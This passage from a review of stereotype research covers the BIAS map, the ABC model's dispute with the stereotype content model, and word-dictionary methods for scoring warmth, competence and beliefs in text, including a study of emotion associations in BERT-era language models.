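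Behaviour also has two dimensions in the BIAS map. It can help or harm a group (Cuddy and colleagues call help "facilitation"), and it can be active or passive. Active behaviour, such as defending someone, insulting them or passing a law that segregates them, takes deliberate effort. Passive behaviour takes less effort and its intention is less obvious. Passive help includes cooperating with people one would not otherwise choose, such as picking a member of a supposedly clever group for a team project. Passive harm includes ignoring people, leaving them out and disregarding their need for housing or healthcare.

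Cuddy and colleagues predicted that warmth would determine active behaviour and competence would determine passive behaviour. They reasoned that because warmth takes priority, people are quick to defend groups that seem friendly and to attack groups that seem hostile. Competence is less urgent, but it suggests control over things that others want, so people seek out competent groups and neglect groups that seem to have nothing to offer.

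| Image of the group | Emotion | Predicted help | Predicted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | Admiration | Active and passive | None |
| Warm, less competent | Pity | Active | Passive |
| Competent, less warm | Envy | Passive | Active |
| Neither warm nor competent | Contempt | None | Active and passive |

On this account, Edith's neighbours would happily carry her shopping but never ask her opinion. The prediction for envied groups is that people will do business with them in ordinary times but may turn on them in a crisis. Cuddy and colleagues give the examples of Jews in Nazi Germany and the Tutsi in Rwanda, whom others blamed for national misfortunes.

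### What the 2007 studies measured

The main study was a telephone survey of 571 adults across the 48 contiguous states, weighted to match the census. It covered 20 groups, five for each combination of warmth and competence, and each participant rated four of them, one per combination. Two items measured each kind of behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the correlations across the 20 group averages, followed in brackets by the correlations across individual participants.

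| Behaviour | Items | Correlation with warmth | Correlation with competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active help | help, protect | .73 (.47) | .08 (.17) |
| Active harm | attack, fight | −.55 (−.34) | −.20 (−.10) |
| Passive help | cooperate with, associate with | .45 (.53) | .77 (.64) |
| Passive harm | exclude, demean | −.24 (−.24) | −.68 (−.50) |

Competence correlated strongly with passive behaviour and weakly with active behaviour, much as predicted. Warmth fit the predictions less well. Across individual participants, it correlated more strongly with passive help (.53) than with active help (.47), although the theory links warmth to active help. When emotions were included, 23 of the 24 predicted correlations were significant, but so were 15 of the 24 that the researchers had not predicted. They attributed most of these 15 to the large sample, which makes even weak correlations significant.

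Emotions were usually more closely related to behaviour than stereotypes were. Across groups, contempt correlated with active harm (.93) and admiration with passive help (.95). Pity correlated with both active help (.51) and passive harm (.65), as the map predicts for a mixed emotion. Envy fit the map less well. It correlated with passive help (.57), but its correlation with active harm across groups was only .22 and not significant.

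The researchers also tested whether emotions mediate the effect of stereotypes, meaning that a stereotype affects behaviour by arousing an emotion. If so, the link between stereotype and behaviour should shrink or vanish once the analysis includes the emotion. Admiration accounted for the whole link between warmth and active help, contempt for the link between warmth and active harm, and pity for the link between competence and passive harm. Envy did not mediate any of the links. In a follow-up study with the remaining 45 participants of the correlational research, anger accounted for the link between envy and active harm. Mediation in a survey is weak evidence about causes, because everyone reported images, emotions and behaviour in the same interview.

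Two experiments, with 350 students in total, tested causes more directly. The students read about an imaginary group of immigrants. One experiment varied how warm and competent the group was meant to seem, and the other varied the emotion it was meant to arouse. Warm groups received more active help and less active harm than cold ones, and competent groups received more passive help and less passive harm than incompetent ones. These differences ranged from 0.60 to 0.72 standard deviations. The emotions also had the predicted effects, though the effects of pity and envy were smaller than those of admiration and contempt.

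A related experiment with imaginary immigrants supported the predictions for every emotion except contempt. The low-status, competitive group was predicted to arouse the most contempt, but it aroused less than the high-status, competitive group. Cuddy and colleagues suspected that participants were reluctant to express contempt for anyone.

None of these researchers observed anyone helping or harming a real group. Participants in the telephone survey reported how Americans treat each group, not how they themselves did, just as participants in the 2002 studies described the views of society at large. A participant who said that Americans exclude homeless people might have been relying on personal experience, the news or a guess based on the group's image. If many guessed, the survey would show that people share a theory about how images lead to treatment, and that theory could be wrong. Breckler's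 results add to the concern, since his correlations were higher when all the measures were verbal.

### Choices, callbacks and observed discrimination

*(Bad) Feelings about Meeting Them?* cites a meta-analysis that combined 57 studies of racial attitudes and discrimination. Discrimination was about twice as closely related to feelings towards the group as to stereotypes and other beliefs. Feelings were related to both observed and self-reported discrimination, while stereotypes were related only to the self-reported kind. These results agree with the BIAS map, which places emotions closer to behaviour than stereotypes. They also mean that the traits people assign to a group are a poor basis for predicting how they will act towards it.

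In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum of money with a recipient who has no say. According to *Impression management in distributive justice*, earlier experiments found that players tended to avoid getting more than a warm recipient and to avoid getting less than a competent one. The first tendency fits the idea that people actively help warm groups. The second fits the BIAS map less well, because dividing money is a deliberate act and the map links competence mainly to passive behaviour. This second tendency looks more like rivalry with people who seem successful.

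*Predicting Human Behavior Toward Members of Different Social Groups* also covers treatment outside the laboratory. *Neuroscientists Create a Computational Model to Predict Discrimination Based on Stereotypes*, a report in *The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education*, describes two applications. Canadian job applicants' chances of a callback varied widely with the race, gender and ethnicity that their names suggested, and perceived warmth and competence predicted who got one. The researchers found similar results for American professors' replies to students who asked for mentoring. Both cases involve real decisions instead of questionnaire answers, but they don't settle whether the BIAS map is right. Ignoring an applicant is passive harm, so the map requires competence to matter more than warmth, and a prediction that combines the two doesn't test that.

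How people treat a group may also depend on how similar they are to it. *Social evaluation* (Koch, Yzerbyt and colleagues, 2020) compares five models of how people judge others, including the SCM and the ABC model. In the ABC model, people behave more generously towards groups whose agency and beliefs resemble their own. Two people who see a group the same way could then treat it differently because their own agency or beliefs differ.

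### The three components in a text

A text can contain all three components. Here is an invented continuation of Edith's sketch:

> At the street party, everyone felt a little sorry for Edith. A neighbour moved her chair into the shade and brought her some cake. When the others met to plan next year's party, nobody thought to ask her.

The trait words in the original sketch (gentle, cheerful, kind) are the cognitive component, and "felt a little sorry for Edith" is the affective component. The behavioural component includes the chair and the cake, which are active help, and the planning meeting, which is passive harm. An analysis of trait words alone would miss everything in the continuation, because it gives Edith no new traits.

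An emotion word in a text counts as affect only if someone directs the emotion at the character. "Cheerful" describes Edith's own mood, so it belongs with her traits. Feelings towards her can come from another character or the narrator, and the reader may react differently from both.

To analyse behaviour, one has to know who did what to whom, which is also the starting point of verb-based measures of a character's power. Active help and harm usually appear as verbs that can be counted. Passive harm is often the absence of an action, so an analyst can see it in a single sketch only if the text mentions it, as the continuation does. Otherwise, the analyst has to compare many sketches to find out whether old characters receive fewer invitations than young ones. A story may also present neglect critically, so a count of harmful acts does not show whether the story presents them approvingly.

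Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021), in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, made an early attempt to go beyond traits and look at emotions. They hoped emotions would be a more stable measure than particular stereotypes, which change with time and place. They studied BERT, RoBERTa and other models of that period, which fill in a missing word in a sentence and are much simpler than current chatbots.

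For each social group, the researchers gave a model five unfinished questions, such as "Why are academics so", and collected its 200 most probable next words for each. After removing repeats, they had 300 to 350 words per group. They looked these up in the NRC emotion lexicon, a list of about 14,000 English words that people have labelled with eight emotions (fear, joy, anticipation, trust, surprise, sadness, anger and disgust) and as positive or negative. "Selfish", for instance, carries the labels anger, disgust and negative. The score of a group for an emotion is a simple proportion:

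score = (words for the group that carry the emotion's label) ÷ (words for the group that appear in the lexicon)

If 230 of a group's words were in the lexicon and 46 of them had the label "disgust", the group would score .20 for disgust. The ten scores form the group's emotion profile.

The smaller version of RoBERTa associated words for liberals and religious people mostly with anger, and words for homosexuals with anger, disgust and fear. BART, which was trained on the same text, showed weaker emotional associations overall. When the researchers compared how each pair of models arranged the groups relative to one another, RoBERTa and BART agreed most, but their correlation was only .44. The small and large versions of the same model showed little or no correlation. One model's profile is therefore a poor predictor of another's, even when their training data are the same.

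Choenni and colleagues also trained models further on 4,354 articles from each of five news outlets. After training on *New Yorker* articles, RoBERTa's words for police officers included "cold" and "deadly", and after training on Fox News articles they included "polite" and "loyal". For some models and groups, about 1,000 articles were enough to change the associations. The researchers warned that they had looked at only a few examples and could not draw firm conclusions about the outlets.

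These profiles measure affect only indirectly. One of RoBERTa's words for liberals was "mad", which may mean that liberals are angry rather than that they make others angry. Its words for Puerto Rico included "battered" and "haunted", which contributed to high scores for fear and sadness, although someone who calls a place battered may well pity it. The lexicon has no label for pity, envy, contempt or admiration, so the profiles cannot directly test the BIAS map. The unfinished questions are also worded as if the group has some striking trait, whereas a story about one person need not imply that.

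Choenni and colleagues did not measure behaviour, because a list of adjectives does not describe anyone acting. To code all three components in a story, an analyst would have to record a character's traits, the emotions others direct at the character, and the acts and omissions that affect the character. The eight verbs in the telephone survey, which include "help", "protect", "exclude" and "demean", would be reasonable starting categories for the acts. Agreement among the three codes would be weaker evidence than agreement among Breckler's measures, because the codes would all come from the same words.

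## The agency, beliefs and communion model and its dispute with the SCM

The SCM and the BIAS map both rely on studies in which researchers asked people to rate groups on warmth and competence. Koch and colleagues objected in 2016 that such ratings cannot show which dimensions people would use on their own. Respondents have to answer about warmth and competence even if they would not have thought of either.

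Koch (2016), in his doctoral dissertation *Good is generally more alike than bad in the information ecology*, illustrates the objection with cars. Researchers who ask only about airbags and top speed will always get a two-dimensional map of cars, and repeating the study will never show whether drivers care about either. The choice of cars matters too. If every car in the sample has the same price and size but a different colour, colour will look like the most important difference between cars.

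Koch's team thought researchers had influenced the results of earlier studies by choosing the dimensions and the groups. Most SCM studies asked only about warmth, competence, status and competition. Participants in the 2002 studies named many of the groups themselves, but the question offered ethnicity, race, gender, occupation and ability as examples, which made some groups more likely to come to mind. In 2013 Pattyn, Rosseel and Van Hiel let people sort pictures however they liked and found five or six dimensions, including old versus young and conventional versus alternative. But the researchers had chosen the pictures, which included senior citizens, punks and hippies, and that choice may have helped produce those two dimensions.

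### From a list of groups to a map

Koch's team first paid 213 Americans to name 40 social groups each, without giving them examples. The team kept the 80 groups that more than 10% of participants had named. White people, Democrats, Black people, poor people and middle-class people were named most often.

Other participants then judged how similar the groups were, without being told what "similar" meant. Someone thinking about warmth might pair lawyers with maids as cold, someone thinking about competence would pair lawyers with nurses, and someone thinking about gender would pair nurses with maids. The pattern of judgments therefore gives clues about which dimensions people used to compare the groups.

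In the first study, 843 people rated pairs of groups on a nine-point scale from very similar to very dissimilar. Eighty groups form 3,160 pairs, so each person rated 80 random pairs, and each pair received about 21 ratings. From the second study on, participants usually dragged group names around a blank computer screen, placing similar groups close together and dissimilar ones far apart. This is much quicker, because moving one name changes its distance from all the others.

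The researchers averaged the distances for each pair and applied multidimensional scaling, the map-drawing method that Rosenberg and colleagues had used on traits in 1968. With this method, a researcher adds dimensions to the map until another one barely improves the fit.

The axes of such a map have no labels. To interpret them, the researchers had other people rate every group on traits such as "poor-wealthy", and then used a technique called property fitting. This technique rotates a straight line through the centre of the map to find the angle at which the groups' positions along the line correlate most strongly with their wealth ratings. A best correlation close to 1 means that wealth rises steadily across the map in that direction, while one close to 0 means that it doesn't do so in any direction.

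### The sixteen trait pairs

The first study used 24 trait pairs, some from existing theories and some that the researchers thought might explain the map. Ratings on many pairs rose and fell together. The researchers sorted the pairs into three sets using principal component analysis, which finds a few underlying scales that summarise many ratings. They kept the 16 pairs that clearly belonged to one set.

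| Dimension | Trait pairs |
|---|---|
| Agency or socioeconomic success | powerless-powerful, dominated-dominating, low status-high status, poor-wealthy, unconfident-confident, unassertive-competitive |
| Conservative-progressive beliefs | traditional-modern, religious-science-oriented, conventional-alternative, conservative-liberal |
| Communion | untrustworthy-trustworthy, dishonest-sincere, repellent-likable, threatening-benevolent, cold-warm, egoistic-altruistic |

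Three of the eight rejected pairs measured ability: incompetent-competent, unintelligent-smart and unable-skilful. The researchers therefore named their first dimension agency rather than competence. A janitor can be cleverer and more skilled than a manager who has more status and money.

The boundary between agency and competence is less sharp than the names suggest. On the two-dimensional map from the first study, "wealthy" had a best correlation of .80 and "competent" only .50, which supports the choice of name. But "smart" reached .67, slightly higher than "dominating" (.65) and far higher than "competitive" (.37), both among the six agency pairs.

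### Two axes and a centre

The 2016 paper reports seven studies with 4,451 participants, and the first six produced two-dimensional maps of groups. In the table, the columns for agency, beliefs and communion give the best correlation between each set of ratings and a line across the map. The last column gives the correlation between a group's communion and its closeness to the centre.

| Study | Task | Groups | Agency | Beliefs | Communion | Communion and closeness to centre |
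|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rate pairs | 80 American | .72 | .90 | .23 | .41 |
| 2 | Arrange on screen | 80 American | .81 | .81 | .18 | .58 |
| 3 | Arrange on screen | 76 German | .90 | .86 | .46 | .75 |
| 4 | Name two dimensions, then arrange | 80 American | .89 | .85 | .38 | .51 |
| 5 | Arrange on screen | 42 American, named without examples | .93 | .94 | .13 | .60 |
| 5 | Arrange on screen | 61 American, frequent in books | .81 | .86 | .12 | .61 |
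| 6 | Choose groups, then arrange | The same 42 | .92 | .94 | .06 | .64 |
| 6 | Choose groups, then arrange | The same 61 | .74 | .90 | .10 | .52 |

Agency and beliefs ran across every map, almost at right angles to each other. Communion instead varied with distance from the middle. The groups that people rated as trustworthy, warm and likable were near the middle, and those they rated as cold or dishonest were towards the edges. On this evidence, people sort groups by power and ideology rather than by warmth, and they like the groups that fall in the middle.

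Later studies tested whether the method had produced this result. People tend to picture power as height, and participants in the second study did place powerful groups higher on the screen (a correlation of .74). In the fourth study, therefore, 66 participants first named the two characteristics that best distinguished the groups, then put the one they had named first on the horizontal axis. The resulting map was much the same, but the labels were less clear-cut. Independent judges assigned 31% of them to beliefs, 28% to agency and 21% to communion, so warmth did feature in the characteristics people named.

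In the fifth study, the researchers asked the same question as Fiske and colleagues had in 2002, but without the examples. Participants' answers produced 42 groups, 40 of which had been on the original list. The researchers also counted how often groups appeared in American books published between 2000 and 2009. Children, women and old people appeared most often, and agency and beliefs still fitted the map best even though neither defines those groups. In the sixth study, participants chose which groups to compare, and agency and beliefs again fitted best.

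A researcher's list of traits can miss something, so the team also asked participants to interpret the maps. The team ranked the groups along nine evenly spaced lines through the centre and asked participants to guess the characteristic behind each ranking. Other participants sorted the guesses. Agency or beliefs received the largest share of guesses for every line, though about a third of the answers in the fifth study were "I don't know".

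In the seventh study, one set of participants sorted groups into boxes by whether their members would be in the same place at the same time, and another set sorted them by whether their members would like each other. The more two groups differed in agency or beliefs, the less often people put them in the same box. In a regression on liking, the weights were −.37 for agency, −.34 for beliefs and only −.06 for communion, although one might expect a group's likability to affect judgments about liking.

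Two features of the method limit these conclusions. Arranging groups on a flat screen encourages people to use two dimensions. Only the first study did not use a screen, and its two-dimensional map reproduced the judgments poorly by the usual standard. Adding a third dimension improved the map, and communion fitted the three-dimensional version moderately well (.47). Koch accepts that the missing dimension could be communion. The correlations in the table also come from averages over many people, which are less noisy than individual judgments.

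### Not the SCM with one dimension added

The 2016 ABC model differs from the SCM in more than the addition of beliefs. Its agency dimension covers power, status and wealth, which the SCM treats as causes of perceived competence rather than part of it. The model has only two axes, agency and beliefs, and a group's communion, the counterpart of warmth in the SCM, follows from its position on them.

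Groups in the middle of the map seem likable mainly because they are neither very powerful nor very powerless, so the usual summary, that people like groups that are average on both axes, needs a qualification. When the researchers used only the ratings and not the maps, communion was higher for groups with average agency, with correlations from .35 to .51 across the samples. For average beliefs, the correlations ranged from −.28 to .06.

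The ABC model predicts that the trade-off between warmth and competence, which Judd and colleagues called compensation, appears only in the upper half of the agency scale, where rich people and managers seem colder than people of middling rank. In the lower half, more agency should bring more communion, so a working person should seem warmer than a homeless one. The SCM allows for groups with low status and great warmth, and its standard example is elderly people. The ABC curve does not explain such exceptions, but they do not refute it, because a correlation of about .4 leaves most of the variation in communion unexplained.

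Readers using the two models would also look for different things in a description. The sketch of Edith is full of words for communion. A reader interested in agency would look for her income, former job or influence in the street, and would find only that her nephew handles the bills. A reader interested in beliefs would ask whether she seems traditional or religious. Koch's team lists elderly people among the groups that Americans see as conservative, so a story about an elderly person might mention churchgoing or old-fashioned manners as readily as cakes.

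A good-or-bad score would largely miss agency and beliefs. In a separate set of ratings, 25 people judged how good or bad each of the 80 American groups was. These ratings correlated .78 with communion and hardly at all with agency (−.01) or beliefs (.07).

Koch's team argue that people track groups' beliefs because conservative groups offer familiar ways of doing things, while progressive groups offer new and riskier ones. A later series of experiments, which Koch, Yzerbyt and colleagues describe in their review *Social evaluation*, tested this with games in which players could settle for a reward or gamble for a larger one. The players then picked delegates to play on their behalf. Those who had learned that caution worked better picked members of conservative groups, and those who had learned that exploring worked better picked members of progressive ones.

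### Why people disagree about who is warm

After Fiske gave a talk at the university where most of the ABC researchers worked, researchers from the two camps started to look for the reason their results differed, and Koch visited her laboratory. In 2020, proponents of both models, including Koch and Imhoff, published the resulting joint paper, *Groups' warmth is a personal matter*, which studied 2,356 participants.

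They proposed that averaging across raters had hidden the importance of warmth. Suppose one person gives men 0 for warmth and women 100, and another does the reverse. Both groups average 50, so warmth seems to make no difference, although it mattered a great deal to both people.

To test it, the joint team asked people in the United States, Germany, South Africa and the Indian state of Tamil Nadu to rate between 30 and 60 groups from their own society. Each person rated every group twice on a single dimension, so that the team could separate real differences of opinion from carelessness. The table gives the share of all variation in the ratings that came from differences between groups on which raters agreed.

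| Place | Agency | Beliefs | Communion |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 55% | 46% | 16% |
| Germany | 55% | 54% | 17% |
| Tamil Nadu | 36% | 13% | 6% |
| South Africa | 30% | 31% | 10% |
| All four | 45% | 37% | 12% |

Differences of opinion about particular groups accounted for 48% of the variation in communion ratings, compared with 32% for agency and 36% for beliefs. People agreed more about which groups are powerful or conservative than about which are warm. In Tamil Nadu, where participants mostly named castes, raters agreed only slightly more about beliefs than about communion, and the margins of error overlap. A scale from conservative to progressive may suit castes less well than the groups that Americans and Germans name.

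The joint team explained the disagreement by similarity. People see a group as warm if they think its agency and beliefs resemble their own, so people who differ in agency and beliefs find different groups warm.

In an invented example, homeless people are rated 1 for agency on a scale from 0 to 10, teachers 5 and rich people 9. Three perceivers place themselves at 2, 5 and 8. Similarity is 10 minus the distance between the perceiver and the group.

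| Perceiver | Homeless people (1) | Teachers (5) | Rich people (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low agency (2) | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Middle agency (5) | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| High agency (8) | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Average | 6 | 8 | 6 |

If people see similar groups as warmer, the low-agency perceiver sees less warmth in more powerful groups, and the high-agency perceiver sees more. The middle perceiver likes teachers best and finds the other two groups equally distant. The averages in the bottom row peak in the middle, even though none of the three has to believe that average groups are the warmest in general. The same happens on a larger scale when most people place themselves near the middle, as the American participants did on agency. The 2016 curve can therefore arise from averaging people whose judgments follow different patterns.

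The measured effects are smaller than this table might suggest. In a study of 291 Americans, each extra point of similarity in agency was associated with about 0.12 points more communion on a scale from 0 to 10, and each extra point of similarity in beliefs with about 0.25 points more. At the rate for agency, the low-agency perceiver in the example, who is six points closer in agency to homeless people than to rich people, would rate homeless people only about 0.7 points higher in communion.

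An experiment with 961 people tested whether people infer a group's communion from its similarity to themselves, or its similarity from its communion. Some participants named four groups they did not belong to, ranging from very powerless to very powerful or from very traditional to very modern. They rated the groups and themselves on that dimension and then rated the groups' communion. Estimated communion rose from 3.3 for the least similar groups to 5.9 for the most similar in agency, and from 2.4 to 7.2 for beliefs. Other participants started with groups they found very trustworthy or untrustworthy, and they saw the trustworthy groups as more similar to themselves. Participants therefore made both inferences. The effect of communion on perceived similarity was weaker than the reverse for beliefs, but the difference was not statistically reliable for agency by the team's criterion. Participants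 chose the groups themselves, however, so a group picked as "very modern" may have been likable for reasons other than similarity.

The last two studies of the joint paper used the on-screen arrangement task again. This time the people who arranged the 30 groups also rated them, so the researchers could analyse the same data in two ways. They could average everyone's judgments and then correlate the averages, as in 2016, or calculate the correlations for each person and then average those.

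| Analysis | Study | Agency | Beliefs | Communion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average first | 7 | .89 | .97 | .59 |
| Average first | 8 | .97 | .97 | .39 |
| Person by person | 7 | .49 | .54 | .46 |
| Person by person | 8 | .59 | .55 | .53 |

When the researchers averaged the data across participants before analysing it, they reproduced the 2016 result. Communion again matched a group's closeness to the centre of the map better than its position along a line across it. When they analysed each participant separately, communion did about as well as agency and beliefs. The ABC side conceded that people use warmth unprompted, and the SCM side conceded that people also use beliefs unprompted.

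The correlations for individuals are inflated because property fitting can choose the best angle for each person. With 30 groups, even random ratings would yield a correlation of about .24. The values in the table are well above that, and the comparison between the three dimensions is fair because the same inflation applies to all of them. The researchers tested only these three dimensions, and youth, attractiveness or foreignness might have fitted some people's maps just as well.

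Agreement matters if stereotypes are defined as widely shared beliefs. If only 12% of the variation in communion reflects shared differences between groups, a group's average warmth predicts any one person's image of it less well than its average status does. The SCM could be defended on the grounds that ABC studies usually ask what participants themselves think, whereas Fiske and colleagues asked how society views a group. People may agree more about a group's reputation than about whether the group deserves it.

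### Sharing money with similar groups

If similarity makes a group seem warm, it should also affect how people treat the group's members. The ABC researchers tested this with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players earn the most in total if both cooperate, but each earns more by not cooperating. In the version Koch, Yzerbyt and colleagues describe, each player had a dollar and could send any part of it to the other, who received double the amount. If both sent everything, they ended up with $2 each. If only one did and the other kept everything, the sender ended up with nothing and the other player with $3.

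Participants played as a member of one of their own groups against one member of each of 30 groups, knowing only each opponent's group. They sent more money to members of groups they saw as similar to themselves in agency and beliefs, even when the analysis controlled for shared membership. Their ratings of the groups' communion explained nearly all of this effect. Similarity in beliefs mattered most to people with strongly conservative or strongly progressive beliefs.

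A follow-up study found the same pattern in dictator games, in which participants divided six cents between themselves and a member of each group. People with extreme beliefs said that their beliefs were more important to them, and this accounted for the difference. The sums were tiny, but participants were making choices with real money, unlike in the BIAS map's telephone survey. The SCM predicts that a group's shared image determines how people treat it, while these games suggest that a conservative and a progressive will treat the same group differently.

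### What the rival teams agreed on

*Navigating the Social World* (Abele, Ellemers and colleagues, 2021) brings together and compares five models, including the SCM and the ABC model. The other three cover how people judge themselves and other individuals, how they judge members of their own group, and how they compare two groups.

The neutral names proposed for the two dimensions are "vertical" and "horizontal". The vertical dimension is about "getting ahead" and covers competence and agency, with ability and assertiveness as its facets. The horizontal dimension is about "getting along" and covers warmth and communion, with friendliness and morality as its facets. The SCM literature had already distinguished these four facets. Conservative-progressive beliefs may be a third dimension, depending on the context.

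Proponents of the other four models endorsed the two-dimensional summary, but those of the ABC model had "not yet" done so. They still held that status and power belong to the vertical dimension and that beliefs are a separate dimension. Abele and colleagues write that studies could settle the dispute by varying whom participants judge, how many people or groups they judge and for what purpose, and by letting participants choose their own dimensions. The ABC proponents would concede only if the vertical and horizontal dimensions continued to take precedence over socioeconomic success and beliefs in most of those conditions.

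Part of the dispute may come from the number of groups that participants judge. Studies of compensation use two groups, SCM studies a dozen or more, and ABC studies over 40. With two groups, a participant can imagine meeting the members and wonder if they would be friendly. With 40, it is easier to sort them by rank and ideology. The participants' purpose seems to have a similar effect. People who wanted to learn about a new group in their neighbourhood asked mostly about warmth, while people who had to analyse the groups in their country asked more about status and beliefs.

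The same approach reduced the disagreement over which dimension comes first by showing that each side was right by its own measure of priority. Warmth came first in experiments that measured how fast people process a dimension or how much weight they give it in an impression. Status is easier to observe and agree on because it shows in titles, qualifications and possessions.

### From two dimensions to six

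The 2025 review *Dimensions of Stereotypes About Groups* uses six dimensions. They are these four facets plus two that describe a group's place in society, socioeconomic status and ideological beliefs. Status is therefore a separate dimension, whereas the ABC model combines it with confidence and assertiveness.

According to the review, each of the six predicts particular behaviours towards groups, including approach, investment, cooperation and inclusion. The trait dimensions mostly rise and fall together, but compensation appears when people meet two unequal groups and want justice or harmony between them.

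The 16 trait pairs of the ABC model cover five of the six dimensions when sorted by meaning. Only the high or progressive end of each pair appears here, and a few pairs could reasonably fit another dimension.

| Dimension | Matching traits among the 16 pairs |
|---|---|
| Morality | trustworthy, sincere, benevolent, altruistic |
| Friendliness | warm, likable |
| Ability | none |
| Assertiveness | confident, competitive, dominating |
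| Status | wealthy, high-status, powerful |
| Beliefs | modern, science-oriented, alternative, liberal |

The gap in ability comes from the three pairs that the researchers dropped in 2016. The original SCM scales have the opposite gap, since they do not measure beliefs and treat status as a cause of the stereotype. A researcher who uses only the 16 pairs, as some have with language models, cannot directly distinguish a group seen as clever from an equally rich and powerful group seen as stupid.

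## Scoring words for warmth, competence and beliefs

To measure warmth, competence or beliefs in a large body of text, a researcher needs a rule that links words to dimensions. The simplest rule is a stereotype content dictionary, a list of words for each dimension. The main alternative uses word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. A researcher can use these numbers to define a line from cold to warm and score any word by where it falls on that line.

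### Growing a word list from 341 seeds

In *Comprehensive stereotype content dictionaries using a semi-automated method*, Nicolas, Bai and Fiske (2021) started from words that psychologists had already used to measure sociability, morality, ability, assertiveness, status, and political and religious beliefs. They added any missing opposites, which brought the list to 341 seed words, and marked each word as high or low. For beliefs, they arbitrarily called the traditional and religious ends high.

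Many words have several senses. "Warm", for instance, can describe a person or a bath. The researchers therefore picked the relevant senses of each word and ended up with 455 senses that two researchers agreed on.

A survey tested the seed words against people's own descriptions of social groups. Each of the 201 participants, most of them white Americans, wrote ten single-word characteristics for each of five groups, from a set of 20 that included Asian, elderly and wealthy people. The seed words covered only 20.2% of the answers. For example, the list included "thief" but not "robber".

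To fill such gaps, the researchers used WordNet, a database that links the senses of English words through relations such as synonymy. A program started from the seed senses and collected the words linked to them. The researchers then identified further topics among the answers that were still missing and expanded those in the same way. This produced 28 dictionaries with 14,449 words in total, on topics including health, work, emotions, family, clothing and beauty. The smallest has seven entries, for answers such as "I don't know".

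The expanded dictionaries covered 77% of the original answers. The researchers had used those answers to improve the dictionaries, which could have inflated the figure, but coverage was 84% in a new sample of 251 people. Both samples described the same 20 groups in single words, so coverage of a short story could be quite different.

The table shows the dictionaries that match the dimensions of the SCM and the ABC model. The high and low counts do not add up to the total because some words have no clear direction.

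| Dictionary | High seed words | Low seed words | Words | High | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociability | friendly, outgoing | unfriendly, shy | 1,210 | 505 | 430 |
| Morality | sincere, fair | insincere, unfair | 2,523 | 477 | 1,865 |
| Ability | intelligent, educated | unintelligent, uneducated | 999 | 611 | 303 |
| Assertiveness | confident, determined | diffident, dependent | 774 | 453 | 269 |
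| Status | wealthy, powerful | poor, powerless | 595 | 291 | 193 |
| Politics | traditional, conservative | modern, liberal | 400 | 87 | 109 |
| Religion | religious, believer | atheist, secular | 818 | 784 | 30 |

The lists are uneven in length, with almost four times as many words for immorality as for morality and very few for lack of religion. Some of the assignments are also debatable. "Competitive" is a seed word for ability, although Koch's team used it to measure agency. "Narrow-minded" is a seed word for the traditional end of politics and "open-minded" for the progressive end, so calling someone narrow-minded counts toward the traditional end even if the text never mentions that person's politics.

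### Prevalence and direction

An analyst needs two scores for each dimension. Prevalence is how much of a description concerns the dimension:

prevalence = (words on the dimension's list) ÷ (all words counted)

Direction is whether those words lean high or low:

direction = (high words − low words) ÷ (words on the dimension's list)

Nicolas and colleagues measured prevalence as a word count, since all their participants gave the same number of answers. Dividing that count by the total number of words makes descriptions of different lengths comparable. The total can include every word or only words that describe the person, but the analyst has to use the same method throughout, because including words like "the" and "of" makes prevalence much smaller.

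Direction runs from −1, when all the listed words in a description are low, to 1, when all are high. If a description has no words on the list, its direction is missing rather than zero, because a sketch that never mentions a character's beliefs does not portray the character as moderate. Direction is unstable in short texts, where a single listed word is enough to produce a score of 1 or −1.

### Do the counts agree with human judgments?

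The researchers compared direction scores with rating scales. The 251 people in the new sample listed up to seven words for each group and then rated the group from 1 to 5 on traits such as "Friendly/Sociable". The direction of the words predicted the ratings, with a standardised coefficient of .36 for warmth and .30 for competence. The warmth words accounted for about 14% of the variation in the warmth ratings. The prediction was much weaker for beliefs, with a coefficient of .16 and about 3% of the variation explained.

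Another 245 people saw random sets of six words from a dictionary and rated how well each set fitted each of 12 themes, on a scale from 1 to 6. They usually gave the highest rating to the intended theme. For example, words from the ability dictionary scored 3.77 for ability and 2.73 for morality. The sociability words scored 3.69 for sociability but 3.46 for emotions, so a count of sociability words probably also includes some emotional language.

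The hardest test used 500 newspaper obituaries, which are continuous prose about one person. Two coders read each one and rated the person on six dimensions. The correlations between their ratings and the dictionary's direction scores ranged from .24 for status to .39 for ability, except for beliefs, where the correlation was .09 and not significant. The coders agreed least about assertiveness, which limits how well any method could match their ratings on that dimension. But they agreed most about beliefs, so the dictionary missed something that human readers could see. The researchers suggest that the obituaries contained too few belief words. Because obituaries are almost always kind, the test also provides little evidence about how the dictionary performs on hostile text.

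These correlations are too weak to score one person from one text. They are more useful for averages over many texts, where errors unrelated to the group tend to cancel out.

### What people mention unprompted

In their 2022 paper on spontaneous stereotypes, Nicolas and colleagues applied the dictionaries to free descriptions of groups in four studies with 1,470 participants. The descriptions covered all the dimensions of the existing models and others that those models omit, notably health, appearance and deviance (how unusual a group seems). The wider taxonomy also covers emotions and geography, which includes foreignness. With these additions, an analyst could count the descriptions that call Edith frail or foreign.

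Free descriptions improved predictions of people's attitudes towards groups compared with scales alone, partly because they covered more dimensions and partly because they showed which dimensions came up most for each group.

People's comments about ability were mostly positive, and their comments about morality were mostly negative. They also tended to mention ability before sociability, which fits poorly with the idea that warmth always comes first.

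*How Does Stereotype Content Differ across Data Sources?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2024) used the adjectives that participants in the 2022 paper gave for ten occupations, along with stereotypes from crowdworkers and ChatGPT and posts from Twitter. Ability and morality came up often, and beliefs hardly at all. Ability was the most common dimension for scientists, engineers, accountants, farmers and nurses. For politicians, more than half of the material collected by explicitly asking for stereotypes concerned morality. The choice of occupations surely favoured ability, because people can do a job well or badly.

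They also report that only about 5% of the adjectives in the 2022 data concerned beliefs. This is consistent with the ABC model, because people can use ideology to arrange 80 groups on a screen without mentioning it when they describe one group. An analyst therefore needs far more text to study beliefs than to study morality.

Even the six dimensions don't cover all the words people use to describe social groups. When participants in the 2022 research were asked which of the scale's traits best matched a word they had written, their most common answer was "No Match". For instance, many people described bankers as well-dressed and nurses as female.

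### Human ratings for 26,000 words

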